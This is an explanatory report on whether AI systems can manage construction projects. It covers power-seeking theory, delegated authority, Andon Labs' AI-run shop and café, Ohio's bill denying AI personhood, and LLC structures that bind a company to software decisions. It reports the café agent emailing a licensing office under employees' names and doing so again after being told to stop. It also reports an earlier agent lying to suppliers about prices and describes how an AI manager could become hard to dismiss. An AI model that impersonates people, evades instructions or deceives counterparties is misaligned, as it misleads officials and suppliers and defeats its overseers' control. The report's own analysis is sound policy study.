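# Procurement, permits and contractor control when AI manages physical construction

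## Who owns, manages and builds a construction project

Construction management is the planning, buying and coordinating needed to turn a site and a set of drawings into a finished building. On a large project, a company pays, a bank lends, architects and engineers design, a public office issues permits, and dozens of firms supply equipment and labor. AI systems already do some of the managing. Samsami (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction*, reviewed the research and found that agents built on language models have reached every part of the field, from safety monitoring to contract management, but aren't mature in any of them. An AI manager, meaning an AI system that plans and coordinates a whole construction project, is still mostly hypothetical. It raises the question of whether an AI could deliver a factory, a data center or a housing block without holding much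 power of its own.

### Why AI safety researchers ask

Power in this debate means the general ability to get things done, through money, land, machines, permissions or influence over people. Many AI safety researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power whatever their goals are, because it helps with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, adds a reason specific to software. An agent with more computing power can run a larger swarm of agents, with more memory and more steps of reasoning, whereas a person can eat only so much.

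One response is to train AI systems to avoid power. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists "power aversion" as a research area, with the aims of building models that avoid power and models that avoid gaining more of it than a task needs. A doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examines whether developers could build smart systems that do not seek power on their own. Some proposals deduct points from an AI's score whenever it becomes more able to achieve goals.

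A rule against gaining power is hard to apply to an AI that manages construction. A data center needs land, a large electricity supply, cranes, and contracts worth many millions of dollars. An AI trained to avoid gaining power might decline to order the generators, which would make it useless as a manager. Its developers could exempt construction purchases, but then the rule wouldn't apply where the AI handles the most money and machinery. A limit of "no more than the task needs" seems more workable, but it leaves open how much a construction manager needs, which depends on how people organize the project as much as on the AI.

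AI companies already give their models rules of both types, some based on need and others on permission. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave asks Claude to avoid acquiring resources, influence or capabilities "beyond what is needed for the current task", even if a user tries to grant an unsafe amount. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) classes acquiring resources as a high-risk activity, which a model may undertake only with explicit authorization. Neither document specifies how large a purchase order an AI manager should be able to sign.

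Some philosophers doubt the premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will therefore pursue power, which other writers tend to conflate. People with scruples often pass up useful advantages. Carlsmith himself says in a later essay that he had left the idea too vague. He now thinks many useful tasks are too short to reward large-scale power-seeking. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding job may have no time to hack into extra computers. He is less sure about longer tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years. Construction is one of these longer tasks, since a large data center campus can stay in construction and expansion for over a decade, according to OpenSpace, a company that sells site-documentation software.

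Carlsmith also distinguishes between shaping an AI's motivations and shaping its options. Dividing powers among the parties to a construction project shapes the AI's options, because it limits what an AI manager could do whatever its motivations are.

### From site purchase to handover

Suppose a company decides to build a data center on farmland at the edge of a town. The company is the owner, which means it holds the land and the finished building and pays for the work. Its staff check each candidate site's size, truck access, zoning rules and existing structures, the checks that the software firm Procore lists for this stage. They also ask the electricity utility how much power it can supply, and when. Limits on grid connections are routine in the busiest regions, according to *A Customized Approach to Data Center Construction*, an article on the law firm blog Gravel2Gavel. The company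 then buys the land, or an option on it, and looks for a lender.

Architects and engineers, the designers, turn the company's needs into drawings. After settling the detailed design, the company applies for permission to build from the permit authority, often a city or county building department. The consultancy Arcadis points out that the company also needs permissions to switch the facility on. *Data Center Development*, a guide from the project-management vendor Mastt, advises owners not to start site work or issue building contracts until they have frozen the design and confirmed the funding and permits.

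That advice is hard to follow exactly because generators, cooling equipment and switchgear (the equipment that routes and interrupts large currents) take a long time to arrive. Mastt itself warns that missing a manufacturer's slot can delay the opening by multiple quarters, so someone may have to commit money while the drawings are still changing. The owner's construction manager, who plans and coordinates the project, divides the rest of the job into work packages, each bought under one contract. Trade contractors, firms that do one part of the work such as concrete or electrical installation, bid for these packages. The winners send in crews, and their own supervisors normally decide the means and methods, or how the crews carry out the work.

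During construction, inspectors from the permit authority visit at set points, sometimes just before one trade covers up another's work, because checking it later would mean breaking something open. Engineers then commission the building by testing equipment at the factory, then on site, and finally running power, cooling and controls together under load. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes commissioning as the process through which the client validates that the building can perform as intended. The contractors then hand over the building and its records, and the company moves in its servers.

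Each party on the way can say no to something.

| Party | Part in the project | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Holds the land, pays, decides what to build | To buy, to sign a contract, to approve a change order (an instruction altering the agreed work, price or date), to accept defective work |
| Lender | Finances part of the cost | The loan itself, or a later installment if the project has not met the loan's conditions |
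| Designer | Produces the drawings and specifications | To put a professional seal on a design that it considers unsafe or unlawful |
| Permit authority | Applies building and land-use rules | A permit, a passed inspection, or permission to occupy the building; it can also order work to stop |
| Construction manager | Plans, coordinates and reports | To recommend a bid or a payment, or to stay on the job |
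| Trade contractor | Carries out one part of the work | To bid, to accept a price, or to continue without payment where the contract or the law allows |
| Crews | Do the physical work | Seriously dangerous tasks, within limits that vary by country, or to keep working for that employer |

An AI manager would need agreement from nearly everyone in this table, but it would not need to hold their powers, which even a human owner with full title to the land does not have. The law firm Bracewell (2026) advises that data center contracts should define which delays excuse a party, and lists utility connections, permitting problems, supply disruptions and lawsuits by neighbors among the common ones. Careful planning can make these delays less likely, but no party to the contract can rule them out.

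### Title, delegated authority and effective control

Title is legal ownership of land, buildings, equipment or money. Delegated authority is revocable permission to make decisions that bind the owner, within stated limits. Effective control is the ability to determine what happens in practice, with or without legal authority. A farmer who builds a barn himself on his own land has all three, but on a data center project different parties usually hold them.

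Suppose the company owns the site, and its construction manager may sign orders of up to $25,000 in the company's name but must send anything larger to the head office. A scheduling program sets the order of tasks, and crane bookings, deliveries and crew rosters follow its output. The company has title, the manager has delegated authority, and the program has effective control over the sequence of work, although no contract mentions it. If the program schedules the roof to be closed before the large cooling units go in, the company can overrule it, but only if somebody spots the problem and has a workable alternative before the crews arrive. Otherwise, the company may have to choose between a long delay and cutting a hole in a new roof.

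*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the common law of agency, under which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) may affect the principal's legal relations, for example by making a contract, while the principal keeps a right of control. The agent must be a person or an organization with legal capacity, so an AI system does not fit the definition. But Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that AI systems raise the same practical problem as human agents, because instructions are always incomplete. An agent told to finish the building by June has to judge whether that covers paying for weekend shifts. Under agency law, the agent should infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, ask.

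Requiring an AI agent to ask for approval also has drawbacks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the trade-off for software agents. If an agent has broad permissions, anyone who slips it a malicious instruction can exploit authority it didn't need. If it has narrow permissions and must request approval each time it needs more, the burden shifts to users, who are likely to approve broad increases just to get on with the work. The same could happen in construction, where a large building can generate hundreds of change orders. An owner's representative who approves forty of them in one afternoon still has formal authority, but the AI system that drafted them has come close to making the decisions.

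A list of an agent's permissions can also omit what it can bring about through others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes two ways this happens in computer systems. An agent without access to sensitive data may still approve someone else's access, and an agent's reach may include the actions of other agents it can influence. Similarly, in construction, a manager with no right to sign contracts may choose which three bids the owner sees, and a manager with no access to the bank account may write the progress report that triggers a payment.

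### The human construction manager as a comparison

People already run large projects that they do not own. In one common American arrangement, the owner signs the trade contracts and a construction manager acts as the owner's adviser or agent, managing the construction without contracting with the trades (Perkins Coie, 2026). AIA Contract Documents' *Construction Manager as Advisor vs. Constructor (CMa vs. CMc)* lists estimating, scheduling, helping to evaluate bids, coordinating the contractors and monitoring progress among the manager's duties. The adviser typically works for a fixed fee and takes no risk on the cost of construction, so savings and overruns pass directly to the owner, according to the American Institute of Architects (AIA, 2025). An attorney told the trade publication Construction Dive that the fee should also be much lower because the manager takes so little risk.

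A manager can instead act as constructor, holding the subcontracts, taking responsibility for the result and often guaranteeing a maximum price. Unlike an adviser, an AI in that position would need the money and legal standing to meet those obligations, either itself or through a company behind it.

Some data center owners use a version of the adviser model called engineering, procurement and construction management, or EPCM. The owner contracts directly with designers, equipment suppliers and trade contractors, and a separate firm with little formal power coordinates them. Bracewell reports that EPCM is common on large or fast-changing projects, but that the owner needs a strong team of its own, bears more of the cost when coordination fails, and has no single party to hold accountable. King & Spalding notes that most large data centers to date have been built under design-build contracts,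 in which one contractor is responsible for both the design and the construction.

The human precedent is good evidence that a manager can do the job without holding title or having authority to sign the large contracts. It is weaker evidence that the owner keeps effective control. Perkins Coie observes that owners who hold all the contracts themselves, with no general contractor, can rarely manage and coordinate the project successfully. An owner who hires a manager to fill that gap will depend heavily on the manager's judgment. Lawyers and architects who write about the arrangement seem aware of this dependence. AIA wants the agreements to state who has final authority over matters such as design decisions, and Pinsent Masons warns that a client can buy in design and construction services but cannot outsource its own capability.

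Owners also rely on facts about human managers that would not hold for an AI, such as how fast they work and how many projects they can run at once. People often hire agents for skills they lack themselves, which already makes the agents hard to check, and Kolt argues that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale will be even harder to check. An AI manager could reissue every crew's schedule several times an hour, faster than anyone in the owner's office could read it. A human manager runs one or a few large projects at a time, whereas copies of one AI system could run hundreds. If 400 copies each place one order at a $25,000 limit, together they spend $10 million, and a mistaken preference for one supplier turns up on every site in the same week.

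A human manager who steers work to a friend's firm risks a lawsuit, the loss of any license the job requires, and possibly prison. Kolt doubts that such threats would deter an AI, which does not by default value money or freedom. Designers could build those interests in, but an AI that valued its own money would have conflicts of interest with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. The company that runs the AI can still pay damages, though liability may fall on people who have never visited the site. An AI manager could also be harder to dismiss. Kolt notes that stopping an AI agent may be impractical where doing so would cause large losses, as it would if the AI had the only up-to-date schedule for a half-built data center.

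An AI manager is easier to limit than a human one in one respect, because its owner can build in a spending cap. OpenAI describes a written record of an agent's permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline, and a timer after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. A spending cap would limit an AI manager's purchases, but it would not have stopped the scheduler from closing the roof too early, because the scheduler never bought anything.

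## Leases, permits and tradespeople for an AI-run shop and café

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. In 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna and a café in Stockholm run by one called Mona. Each agent had to get existing premises ready to open (a fit-out) rather than construct a building, which required a lease, permits, utility contracts and a few tradespeople. Andon gave each agent a fixed budget, so the two cases also show some problems that a budget does not prevent.

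Most of what outsiders know about the setup comes from Andon's own blog posts, as journalists and bloggers have quoted them. Andon wants AI to run organizations without people supervising each step, so it has some reason to play down its staff's help. Reporters who visited the café could look at the shelves and talk to the barista, but they did not see who filled in the forms.

### The shop in San Francisco

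Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on the shop. They then gave Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and the job of opening a store, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna also had a phone, an email address and cameras, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna's $100,000 budget could not have covered the full rent, which was $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three years.

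An automated summary of the story, *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, lists site selection among Luna's tasks. This does not match Backlund's account in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, in which the founders signed the lease and explained the instructions to Luna. The summary also credits Luna with setting up internet service, a security system and trash collection, but says Luna struggled with some legal permits. The founders helped with those permits.

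Luna found painters for the walls on Yelp, sent an inquiry and paid them after the job. It also found a contractor for the furniture and shelving. Luna did not need to own or lease property to hire the painters, because painters rarely ask who owns a building, and a phone number and a working card are enough for a job of that size. Because Luna paid afterwards, the painters bore the risk of not being paid, and Luna could withhold money for bad work. Luna could presumably check a painted wall through the cameras, but not any wiring behind it.

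*On Running a Real Business*, an archived post written in Luna's voice, lists the bank account, procurement, email and phone as under Luna's control. For other things, Luna has to ask the shop's staff or "the Board". The post also describes the lease as given to Luna by Andon, but in law Luna received only the use of the premises. Human beings or their company are still the tenants and owe the rent, and the landlord still owns the building.

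### The café in Stockholm

Andon followed the same order in Sweden. Mona received the lease and some starting capital only after somebody had found the premises, according to the AFP report in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* (byline lukaspetersson), the company says "we signed a lease" for the space and "gave it to an AI named Mona". The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the café's website names an operating company. Some American legislators want to bar AI systems from holding property, for example through a bill in Ohio, but such a ban would have made no difference here because the company signed the lease.

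Mona read the lease and listed the tasks in order of priority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* names the critical ones as registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. PYMNTS does not mention who paid the deposit. If it came out of Mona's starting funds of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), it used up almost half of them before the café had made any sales.

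Andon told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details alone, and ask for new tools if needed, according to *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report (Brooks, 2026). Mona then arranged the café's electricity and internet service and got permits to handle food and to put tables outside. It also filed tax registration paperwork, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). A screen on the café's wall tracks the money from March 15, and the café went live on April 18, so setup seems to have taken about five weeks.

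Swedish authorities handle much of this paperwork online, and many of their services require a login with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individual people and that an AI system cannot get. Mona could apply directly for the outdoor seating permit because the police service did not require BankID. Brooks does not say whether an Andon employee had to log in with BankID for the food permit or the utility contracts, so it is hard to tell how much of the paperwork Mona could have finished alone.

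An outdoor seating permit depends on where the tables will stand. Mona had never seen the street outside the café, but it generated a sketch and submitted it. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit, according to a passage from Andon's post that *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes. It is unclear whether anyone measured the pavement for the second version.

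Mona needed a photograph and a few measurements for the drawing, which a barista could have supplied in ten minutes. More authority would not have helped. The police caught the mistake, as a permit authority should, but they might well have missed a sketch that was wrong by only half a meter.

Mona also scheduled a delivery to the café for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without working out that the driver had no code or key, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona had the authority to order the goods but depended on people with keys to get them inside.

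### Emails under employees' names

Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After Andon told it to stop, Mona did it again under a different employee's name, PYMNTS reports.

The sender's name matters more in alcohol licensing than in most correspondence, because the authority assesses the people behind the business. Bodens kommun, a municipality in northern Sweden, requires applicants to pass a test on alcohol law and checks that they and their company are suitable, partly by reviewing their finances and a police statement. Stockholm's procedure may differ in detail. An official who receives an email from a named employee may reasonably assume that the employee knows about the application and will answer for it.

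The chances of Mona's café getting an alcohol permit were doubtful anyway, because it had no stove. Until June 1, 2026, a restaurant needed its own kitchen to get a permanent permit, according to *Food service requirement abolished*, a notice on Verksamt, the Swedish government's website for businesses. Brooks does not list an alcohol permit among those Mona obtained.

The second round of emails has at least two possible explanations. Mona may have lost track of the instruction, or it may have read the instruction narrowly, as a ban on using one colleague's name. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon's technical staff, blamed Mona's repeated ordering mistakes on its limited context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. An instruction can drop out of that window as easily as a record of a past order. Better memory would fix that problem but might not stop Mona from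 reading instructions too narrowly.

Andon had limited Mona's authority through an instruction, and Mona broke it. A spending cap would not have helped, since the emails cost almost nothing. Andon could have set its mail system to hold every message to a public authority until an employee released it. That would work whether Mona had forgotten the instruction or found a way around it, but it would cause some delay and take some of an employee's time.

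### Who decided, who signed and who could undo it

The table lists the steps in both cities separately. Its last column, on who could have reversed each step, is based mostly on how leases, service contracts and permits ordinarily work, because the reports seldom include this information.

| Step | Who decided | Who signed or submitted | Who did the work | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
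| Lease, San Francisco | Founders | Founders | Founders | Founders or landlord, within the lease terms |
| Internet, security and trash collection, San Francisco | Luna | Account holder not reported | Service companies | Luna or Andon, by canceling |
| Permits, San Francisco | The issuing authorities | Not reported | Luna, with the founders' help | The issuing authorities |
| Painting | Luna | Luna placed the order | Painters from Yelp | Luna or Andon, by paying for another coat |
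| Furniture and shelving | Luna | Not reported | A contractor | Luna or Andon, by paying for removal |
| Lease, Stockholm | Andon | Andon | Andon | Andon or landlord, within the lease terms |
| Electricity and internet, Stockholm | Mona | Account holder not reported | Utility companies | Mona or Andon, by canceling |
| Food registration | The food authority | Mona | Mona prepared the paperwork | The food authority |
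| Outdoor seating | Mona to apply, police to approve | Mona, without BankID | Mona drew the sketch, police reviewed it | Police, or Andon by giving up the seats |
| Emails to the alcohol licensing office | Mona | Mona, under employees' names | Mona | Nobody once sent, though Andon could write a correction |

Andon handled the two leases itself, and they were probably the largest commitments in either project. It delegated nearly everything that a business can cancel or redo for a modest sum. That division seems sensible, though the reports don't make clear whether Andon planned it or the landlords wanted a human signature. The reports also don't name the account holders, which matters because an electricity company will pursue whoever is named on the contract for an unpaid bill. That has to be a person or a company, since an AI system cannot owe a debt.

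Andon was also able to replace the manager. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, and by June Andon had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, noticed that Mona's instructions had become fussier and now required him to count stock down to the box. The tenant stayed the same, so Andon did not have to negotiate the change with the landlord. If an AI manager could hold a lease or permit itself, its owner would need to have those transferred before replacing it.

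### Officials and suppliers who had not agreed to take part

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objects to the experiment because he does not think it ethical to run experiments that affect real-world systems and steal people's time. He cites the sketch and Andon's admission that Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel mistaken orders. He wants the experimenters to keep a human operator in the loop for outbound actions that affect others.

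Andon set up the shop and café to prepare for wider use of AI. Backlund wants to understand how AI models behave in situations he expects to become common. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that AI will be a big part of society and that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. According to PYMNTS, Andon regards the café as a controlled environment for finding failures before AI agents operate without oversight.

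Andon's safeguards mainly protect the staff. Andon formally employs the workers at both the shop and the café, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the shop's workers have guaranteed pay and legal protections. In Stockholm, an Andon employee who lives near the café looks after the register and the technical side, though she rarely visits. These measures don't help a police officer who is sent an invented drawing, so Andon has not really answered Willison's criticism.

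The objection is stronger for officials than for suppliers. A supplier can charge for changes, ask for payment in advance or drop a customer. When Mona placed ten separate orders with one disposables supplier in 48 hours, it wasted $106 on delivery fees, so the café paid for at least part of the nuisance. The police have to process every submission they receive. Returning poor sketches from people running small businesses is already part of the job, but a person has usually spent an hour on a bad sketch, which discourages a second careless attempt, while an AI agent can produce another in seconds. A permit office might struggle with several hundred agents like Mona, even if it could cope with one.

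Andon's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, says that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". That may be right where an agent takes thousands of actions a day and the reviewer stops reading them. The claim is less convincing for a café, which sends only a handful of applications to public authorities in its first year. An Andon employee could have read every application, and anyone who knew the street would have noticed the sketch.

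Emrah Karakaya, an associate professor of industrial economics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The operating company would probably be legally liable. Karakaya is more broadly concerned about running such a business without an organization around it that would notice mistakes in time, and listing a company name on a website does not provide one.

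### From a fit-out to a large project

Luna and Mona are fair evidence that an AI manager can hire small trades and get simple permits with a card, a phone and an email account. They are much weaker evidence about projects where mistakes are hard to reverse. A second coat would have fixed the problem if Luna had chosen the wrong paint, but a foundation in the wrong place may have to be removed along with everything built on it.

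Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. It had that option because groceries are sold everywhere. A data center owner who misses a generator maker's deadline has no similar backup, so the same mistake could leave construction crews idle for months.

Structural work also brings in people neither agent had to deal with. An engineer may have to sign the drawings, and an agent cannot replace that professional signature by writing under a colleague's name. Inspectors have to see the reinforcement before the concrete covers it. The trades also depend on each other. Luna had painters and a furniture contractor in one small shop, and if the painters had been two days late, the shelves could have waited. On a large site, a late crew can hold up ten others, each with a contract that may entitle it to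 compensation.

A café's utility contracts are also a poor guide to a data center's, because the café buys electricity through an existing connection. A data center's owner has to ask for capacity that may not exist yet, and the utility will want money and a reliable counterparty before it starts building.

The painters accepted the risk of being paid after the work was done, but a contractor with a $40 million package will usually want to know who the client is and where the money comes from, and will expect payments as the work proceeds. Negotiation also needs more care at that size. In an earlier vending-machine simulation by Andon, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. A trade contractor who discovered such a lie during bidding might withdraw or sue, and the owner would have to handle the consequences.

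Some of the café's problems may disappear as models improve. The sketch and the emails date from Mona's first weeks, when it ran on Gemini. But better models have not yet made the café profitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Andon has chosen to keep the café open, but a bank that had lent money for a half-finished factory would probably be less patient.

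## Land ownership: Ohio's bill against AI holding property

A bank that lends for a factory usually takes a mortgage on the site so it can have the land sold if the borrower stops paying. Only the holder of title can grant that mortgage, and the holder can also sell the site, lease part of it and keep other people off it. Buildings fixed to land ordinarily belong to whoever owns the land, so an owner who dismisses the construction manager mid-project keeps the foundations and the steel frame.

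A builder can work without any of these rights. It needs permission to enter, room for cranes and materials, and enough time to finish, which the construction contract normally provides. Title to the site doesn't cover the lot next door, so somebody usually has to get the neighbor's consent if the arm of a tower crane will swing over it. American states generally let an unpaid contractor file a lien, a claim against the property that can end in a forced sale. A lien helps the contractor get paid, but it gives no right to occupy or run the site.

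An AI manager could work on the same terms, with access to the site's cameras, records and schedules for as long as the owner allows. If the AI held title to the building, whoever hired it could no longer dismiss it and keep the building.

### The text of House Bill 469

State representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Two of its twelve sections would directly affect who may run a construction project.

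Section 1357.04 bars AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" within a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and makes any such appointment void. In company law, a manager runs the company on its owners' behalf. A construction manager runs a project, often from an outside firm, so the section probably doesn't cover an AI that coordinates trade contractors. But "similar role" is vague, and a company that listed an AI as head of construction on its organization chart would risk a dispute. The bill has no rule on whether a void appointment would also void purchase orders placed with suppliers.

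Section 1357.05(A) would stop the law from recognizing an AI as a legal entity capable of owning, holding title to or "controlling" property, from land to bank accounts. An AI could still direct deliveries, deciding when the gates open and where the crane goes, because it doesn't need that legal recognition to do so. Subsection (B) also covers assets "managed" by an AI system, so the drafters evidently expected AI to manage property.

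Strohacker (2025), the legislature's analyst, summarizes the clause slightly more broadly in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, as a ban on recognizing AI as an "owner, controller, or title holder", without the reference to legal entities. Even so, an AI that only manages a site for a company is probably outside the ban, though this is less clear for an AI with sole control of the project's bank account.

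Subsection (B) attributes everything an AI manages to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation". If a landowner hires a management firm that runs its own AI, the bill, read literally, would attribute the half-built data center to the firm, or even to the software developer, rather than to the landowner. A court would surely avoid that result, but a lender might want the wording fixed before lending.

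The bill will probably lapse. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025, and no committee report since. Ohio's legislature works in two-year terms, and a bill dies if it isn't on its way to the governor when a term ends, according to the law firm Benesch's *Ohio's 2024 Lame Duck Session* (2025). Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, puts the lawmakers' deadline in December. Similar wording may survive elsewhere, however. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a 2026 committee bill, has nearly identical clauses on managers and property.

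### Laws already in force

The enacted laws are much shorter. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), a section that dates from 2022, artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the sponsor had to revise the first draft within days, apparently because it threatened the legal status of corporations and also of people, since humans are animals.

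The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, legislatures and other rulemaking bodies from granting or recognizing personhood for AI, along with land, buildings and the weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged the law in court as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

Tennessee followed in April 2026. The bill's sponsors had complained about companies appointing AI-powered robots as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026), but the law only excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy bill tracker, *HB 849*). A Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

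The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also counts North Dakota among the states with a ban. But according to Liebman's more exact account, legislators there removed the prohibition from the bill and passed a general definition of "person" instead.

The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee mainly prevent future judges and officials from extending personhood to AI without a change in the statute. They don't restrict an AI's management of a site, and they don't take land from any AI system, since none owned any. Liebman found no court or jurisdiction that had recognized an AI as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a robot a citizen, which was probably a publicity stunt.

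### A company that has to follow software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software can still get most of the practical benefits of personhood through an ordinary limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts and can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern first described the idea in *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014).

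The procedure has four steps. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which a software system determines the company's actions, transfers the system's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the company, and then withdraws. The company can still buy land, sign contracts and sue, but no member remains to overrule the software. The company must still obey outside regulation, and the state can move to dissolve it.

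The lawyer Matt Scherer objects to the last step. As Bayern reports in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Scherer argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, because New York's statute, for example, defines one as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute sometimes allows an LLC to continue without members. Virginia's statute even allows an LLC to begin without members.

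Bayern seems to be right that an LLC can exist without members for a while, but whether it can do so indefinitely is less certain. New York's statute and the model act that many states follow both set a default time limit for replacing the last member, so a founder in those states would need a way around that limit.

Lauren Scholz's work on contracts that defer to algorithms suggests that such an operating agreement might be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce vaguer agreements and that the founder can make this one as specific as necessary. Lynn LoPucki warned that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises, but that warning is about consequences and doesn't show that Bayern has misread the statutes.

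Bayern also describes versions that avoid the dispute over companies with no members. In one, two LLCs become each other's only member, and the founder leaves both. In another, the founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. Twenty promise in advance to vote no, which leaves at most 980 to approve. Bayern calls these members "powerless figureheads". Four friends of the project would work equally well as members if the agreement required a unanimous vote to interfere and they had signed contracts not to interfere.

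In a post on a University of Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one whose thousands of members can act only unanimously. The difference is very small when it comes to controlling a construction site. Bayern is predicting how courts would read the statutes, and a judge in a real case might find a way to block the arrangement. The company with powerless members is harder to challenge, because ordinary businesses often use supermajority rules.

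### One site under three arrangements

Developers often create a project company to own a large project's site and borrow for that project alone. Suppose one such company owns sixty acres for a data center, and the AI manager concludes that the company should sell the eastern ten acres to pay for generators.

If people run the company and the AI only advises, the directors can reject its recommendation. They may find the recommendation hard to judge, especially if the AI also prepared the cash forecast, but no sale happens without their approval. They can also end the AI's access, and the company keeps the land and everything built on it.

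Suppose the same company also lets the AI sign for it. A sensible owner would limit that authority to purchases below a set amount and exclude land sales. The directors can withdraw the authority, although the company would probably have to honor orders already placed, and perhaps later orders placed with suppliers who didn't know it had been withdrawn. The company's title to the land is still useful to the directors, because the company keeps the site even if the AI chooses the wrong generator.

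Now suppose the operating agreement binds the company to do what the AI decides. The company has four human members, who have promised not to interfere and can change the agreement only by unanimous vote. If the AI decides to sell the ten acres, the company must sell, even if three of the members think the price is absurd. County land records would look the same as in the other two cases, since the company holds title in all of them. The members may be entitled to the profits, but they can't refuse the sale or dismiss the manager. They would have to rely on an outsider, such as a lender with a mortgage on the ten acres or a court willing to dissolve the company, which Bayern says courts rarely do.

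The amendment clause therefore reveals more about who controls the land than the name on the deed does. Bayern points out that a sole member who stays in the company can, by default, rewrite the operating agreement at any time, which leaves the software little freedom. Each added consent requirement reduces the members' control, so over several amendments a company could move from an AI that only signs documents to one whose decisions bind the members, without any change of ownership.

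House Bill 469 would only partly cover a company bound by an AI's decisions. The property clause wouldn't apply, because the company, not the AI, owns the land. The clause on managers might apply if a court decided that the AI serves in a "similar role". But American courts normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed, so the clause might not reach a company formed in another state that buys land in Ohio.

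### For and against a ban

Supporters of the bill care most about liability. "We want the human to be liable for any misconduct," Claggett told Fox News. The Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the bill would stop a corporation from deploying an AI agent and then disclaiming the harm the agent causes. If an excavation cracks a wall of the house next door, the neighbor needs someone to sue, and an inspector needs to reach someone who will stop the digging.

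Liebman notes that some scholars would rather make AI systems themselves liable, which would probably mean letting them own property so that they could pay damages. The risk is that the people behind an AI would use it to avoid liability, as some owners now use companies. A developer could give the AI a small bank account and tell every injured neighbor to seek compensation from it. One collapse on a construction site can cost far more than the manager's fee, so this risk seems a good reason to keep liability with the people and companies that profit.

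Ohio's bill makes an AI's "owner" or user responsible for harm the AI causes, but the owner can be a corporation rather than a human. A project company bound to follow its AI's decisions would qualify, so a neighbor harmed by the construction might be suing a company that the AI controls. Section 1357.11 would let the neighbor pursue the parent company in some cases, for example if the neighbor could prove that the parent had deliberately given the project company too little money to pay damages.

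TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, told the Ohio committee that product liability law already covers defective design and that the bill would mostly add uncertainty. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity center at Cleveland State University, disputed the point about existing law because courts often don't treat software as a product. Both considered the bill's definition of AI too broad. Scott said it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Read that way, it would also cover the scheduling software that builders have used for decades. Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

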